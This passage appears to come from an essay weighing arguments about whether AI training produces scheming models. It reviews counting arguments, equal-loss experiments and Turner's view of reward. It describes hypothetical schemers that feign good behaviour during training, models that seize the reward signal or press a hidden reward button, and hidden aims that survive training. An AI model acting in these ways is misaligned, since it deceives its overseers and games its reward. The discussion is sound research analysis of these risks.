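Slack helps a schemer survive training despite the computation its extra reasoning takes. But it also helps a well-meaning model that sometimes gives up reward, for instance by reporting a broken test instead of exploiting it. Training that selected only for maximum reward might remove the well-meaning model and keep the schemer, which has a reason to get as much reward as it can. So more slack doesn't necessarily make scheming more likely. Carlsmith estimated a probability of about 25 per cent that ordinary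 training methods would produce a schemer, if they produced goal-directed models sophisticated enough to scheme.

### Counting solutions

If many solutions remain open, one might try counting them. Many goals would give a capable model strategic reasons to behave well during training, while developers would endorse only a few goals. A simple counting argument treats every goal as equally likely and concludes that training will probably produce a schemer.

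Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticised this reasoning in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), pointing out that it would also prove that neural networks can't generalise. Suppose a network learns the answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions and then meets 1,000 new ones. All 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways of answering the new questions are consistent with what it learned, but only one gets them all right. If every way were equally likely, networks would do no better than chance on new questions. They usually do much better, so training doesn't choose evenly among the functions that fit the training data. Belrose and Pope also doubted that a network has a separate place for a goal, which training fills by picking from a long list of possible goals.

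Hubinger replied that the argument should count parameter settings, or programs weighted by simplicity, rather than functions. This reply answers the comparison with overfitting, because functions that generalise may correspond to far more parameter settings than functions that don't. It also makes the argument depend on whether such a weighting favours deceptive models, which can't be determined from the number of possible goals.

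Carlsmith had already set aside the strict counting argument in favour of what he called a "hazy" one. He argued that a model could scheme and still get high reward in many ways, so we should give scheming substantial weight unless we have a specific reason to think training avoids it. This is a fair reason to take scheming seriously, but it doesn't support a particular probability. Belrose and Pope are right about the strict argument, and their objection holds equally well before and at convergence. It shows that counting goals can't establish that training produces schemers, but it doesn't show that training avoids them.

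### Models with equal loss

There is direct evidence that training is more likely to reach some solutions than others with the same loss. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2023) trained networks to fill in missing tokens, mostly in artificial text. They generated some of this text from a formal grammar, so they could calculate the true probabilities and the lowest possible loss, which was 3.196 nats. They tested whether a simple classifier could recover the grammar's hidden symbols from each network's internal representation of a sentence.

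| Model | Pretraining loss (nats) | Accuracy, task A | Accuracy, task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training designed to spoil the tasks | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table of the true probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The first two models have the same design and 235 million parameters, and their losses differ by 0.002 nats. The lookup table was built to store the exact probabilities, so it is a perfect predictor, but it did worst on both tasks. Perfect prediction therefore doesn't require a useful internal account of how the text arose.

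Training kept changing the models after their loss had levelled off. In one run with 41 million parameters, accuracy on a related task kept rising although the loss was already near its minimum. This happens because each batch changes the parameters of even a perfect predictor. If a model correctly gives a fair coin a 0.5 probability of heads, a toss that lands heads still moves its parameters one way, and tails moves them the other. These changes average to zero, but individually they keep the parameters moving among settings with the same loss.

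Liu and colleagues prove that this movement drifts towards flatter regions, where disturbing the parameters raises the loss less. They measure flatness by the trace of the Hessian, the sum of the loss's second derivatives, which is lower where the loss is flatter. With θ̂ for the parameters and Γ for the set of settings that reach the lowest loss, the drift follows

$$d\hat{\theta}(t)=-\tfrac{1}{4}\nabla_{\Gamma}\,\mathrm{Tr}\!\left[\nabla^{2}L(\hat{\theta})\right]dt$$

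The proof assumes that Γ is a smooth, connected surface, and it applies in the limit of a very small learning rate. In a workshop version of the paper, Liu and colleagues reported a trace of 8.0 for the ordinarily trained model and 19.3 for the deliberately spoiled one. Flatness also varied with training length and model size, and among models with equal loss, flatter ones did better.

The differences were smaller on natural text. Two networks with 330 million parameters were trained on books, one with the usual regularisation and one without. Both reached a loss of 1.85, but the unregularised one scored 1.3 to 1.4 points lower on two language tests. Neither reached the minimum loss, and the workshop paper describes doing so as computationally challenging for large real datasets. Above the minimum, networks with the same loss can also make different predictions. All the networks in these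 experiments filled in gaps instead of predicting the next token, and no experiment measured goals. The results are still enough to refute a general claim that a low loss, or even the lowest possible loss, determines what training has produced.

### Reward and the convergence theorems

In reinforcement learning, a model acts, receives a numerical reward and becomes more likely to repeat what earned it. Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues against assuming by default that enough of this training produces a model whose goal is reward itself, and which would seize control of the reward signal if it could. In his account, reward changes the model's parameters by strengthening whatever computations led to the rewarded behaviour, and these need not include any thought about reward.

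Convergence theorems seem to contradict Turner, because they prove that certain algorithms reach the policy with the highest possible reward. He replies that real training doesn't meet their assumptions. Q-learning, for example, keeps a table of the estimated value of every action in every situation. The proof that it converges requires the learner to try every action in every situation infinitely often. An agent in the real world that tried everything, including jumping off a roof, would be destroyed before it could learn. Turner's own example is a drug on the other side of the world. If human learning met the theorems' conditions, it would eventually lead a person to travel there and take the drug, but human learning doesn't work that way.

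A hidden button that gives a huge reward illustrates the size of the gap. If a model has a one-in-a-trillion chance of pressing the button in each episode, and training lasts a billion episodes, it has a 0.1 per cent chance of ever pressing it during training. In the other 99.9 per cent of runs, the reward has no effect on the model because the model never receives it.

Turner's argument is a strong objection to inferring a model's goal from the optimum of its reward function, but it is weaker as a forecast of what models will do. A language model can learn from text that such a button exists, and if it already pursues high scores, it might press the button on purpose the first time it gets the chance. The argument doesn't rule this out, since it concerns what the theorems guarantee.

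The evidence from pretraining doesn't settle how far post-training optimises a model. The post-training objective may be a reward or a person's preference between two answers, so researchers can't measure the distance from the optimum by comparing the model's loss with the entropy of a fixed text. In reinforcement learning, the model also generates much of its own training data, and developers may reuse a small set of prompts or examples many times, so training is no longer a single pass over the data. Developers also don't use the Chinchilla formula to divide compute between model size and data. They may stop when a test score peaks, when the model starts to exploit flaws in the reward, or when the model is due for release. Post-training could therefore optimise a model very heavily for a narrow reward, or hardly at all, even if pretraining stopped far from convergence.

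### The same objection to reassuring arguments

People also use the perfect predictor to argue that pretrained models are safe. They reason that a fully trained model would just output the true probabilities, and that training would have removed any aims of its own. The objections to the alarming arguments apply here too. No language model is known to have reached a perfect predictor's loss. If one did, its loss would show only that its outputs were right on the text, and a lookup table and a system that plans could produce the same outputs.

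An aim could also survive training if it affected predictions only on inputs that rarely or never appear in the training text, since errors on those inputs barely change the average loss. Further training would push against the aim only when such an input appeared.

Like the malign prior argument, the error bound for Solomonoff's predictor applies to an ideal procedure. Anyone who dismisses the malign prior because no real system does Solomonoff induction therefore can't use the bound to show that real systems are safe. The bound implies that enough data will overwhelm a manipulating program, but the amount needed depends on the length of the shortest program for the source, which nobody can compute in general. A commenter under Wyeth's post proposes a practical version with a similar bound that considers only programs up to a certain length and running time. Another replies that these limits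 would exclude any program that computes our own universe, leaving only more efficient predictors, which could have goals.

Defenders of the alarming arguments add that harmful solutions may appear long before convergence. None of the three conditions for deceptive alignment requires a minimal loss. A model must understand its training well enough to act on it, and models acquire many abilities while their loss is still falling. They already predict text better than people do, even though much of their reducible loss remains. On this view, the limit was only a convenient way to think about strong optimisation, and moderate optimisation might be enough to produce harmful solutions.

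That reply is correct about what the missing convergence can show. If an argument works only at the limit, then real models' distance from the limit removes its support, and the probability of a harmful goal returns to whatever the other evidence suggests, rather than to zero. But accepting the reply means giving up the main attraction of arguing from the limit, which was being able to draw conclusions about a model without examining how it was trained. Anyone who claims that deception appears partway through training has to explain what would produce the goal and why training would reinforce it, and has to provide evidence from models that exist. The claim that ordinary pretraining produces no goals needs the same kind of evidence. Liu and colleagues' spoiled model was only 0.002 nats worse than the ordinary one, and they could see what was wrong with it only by testing it on the tasks and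 measuring the flatness of its loss.
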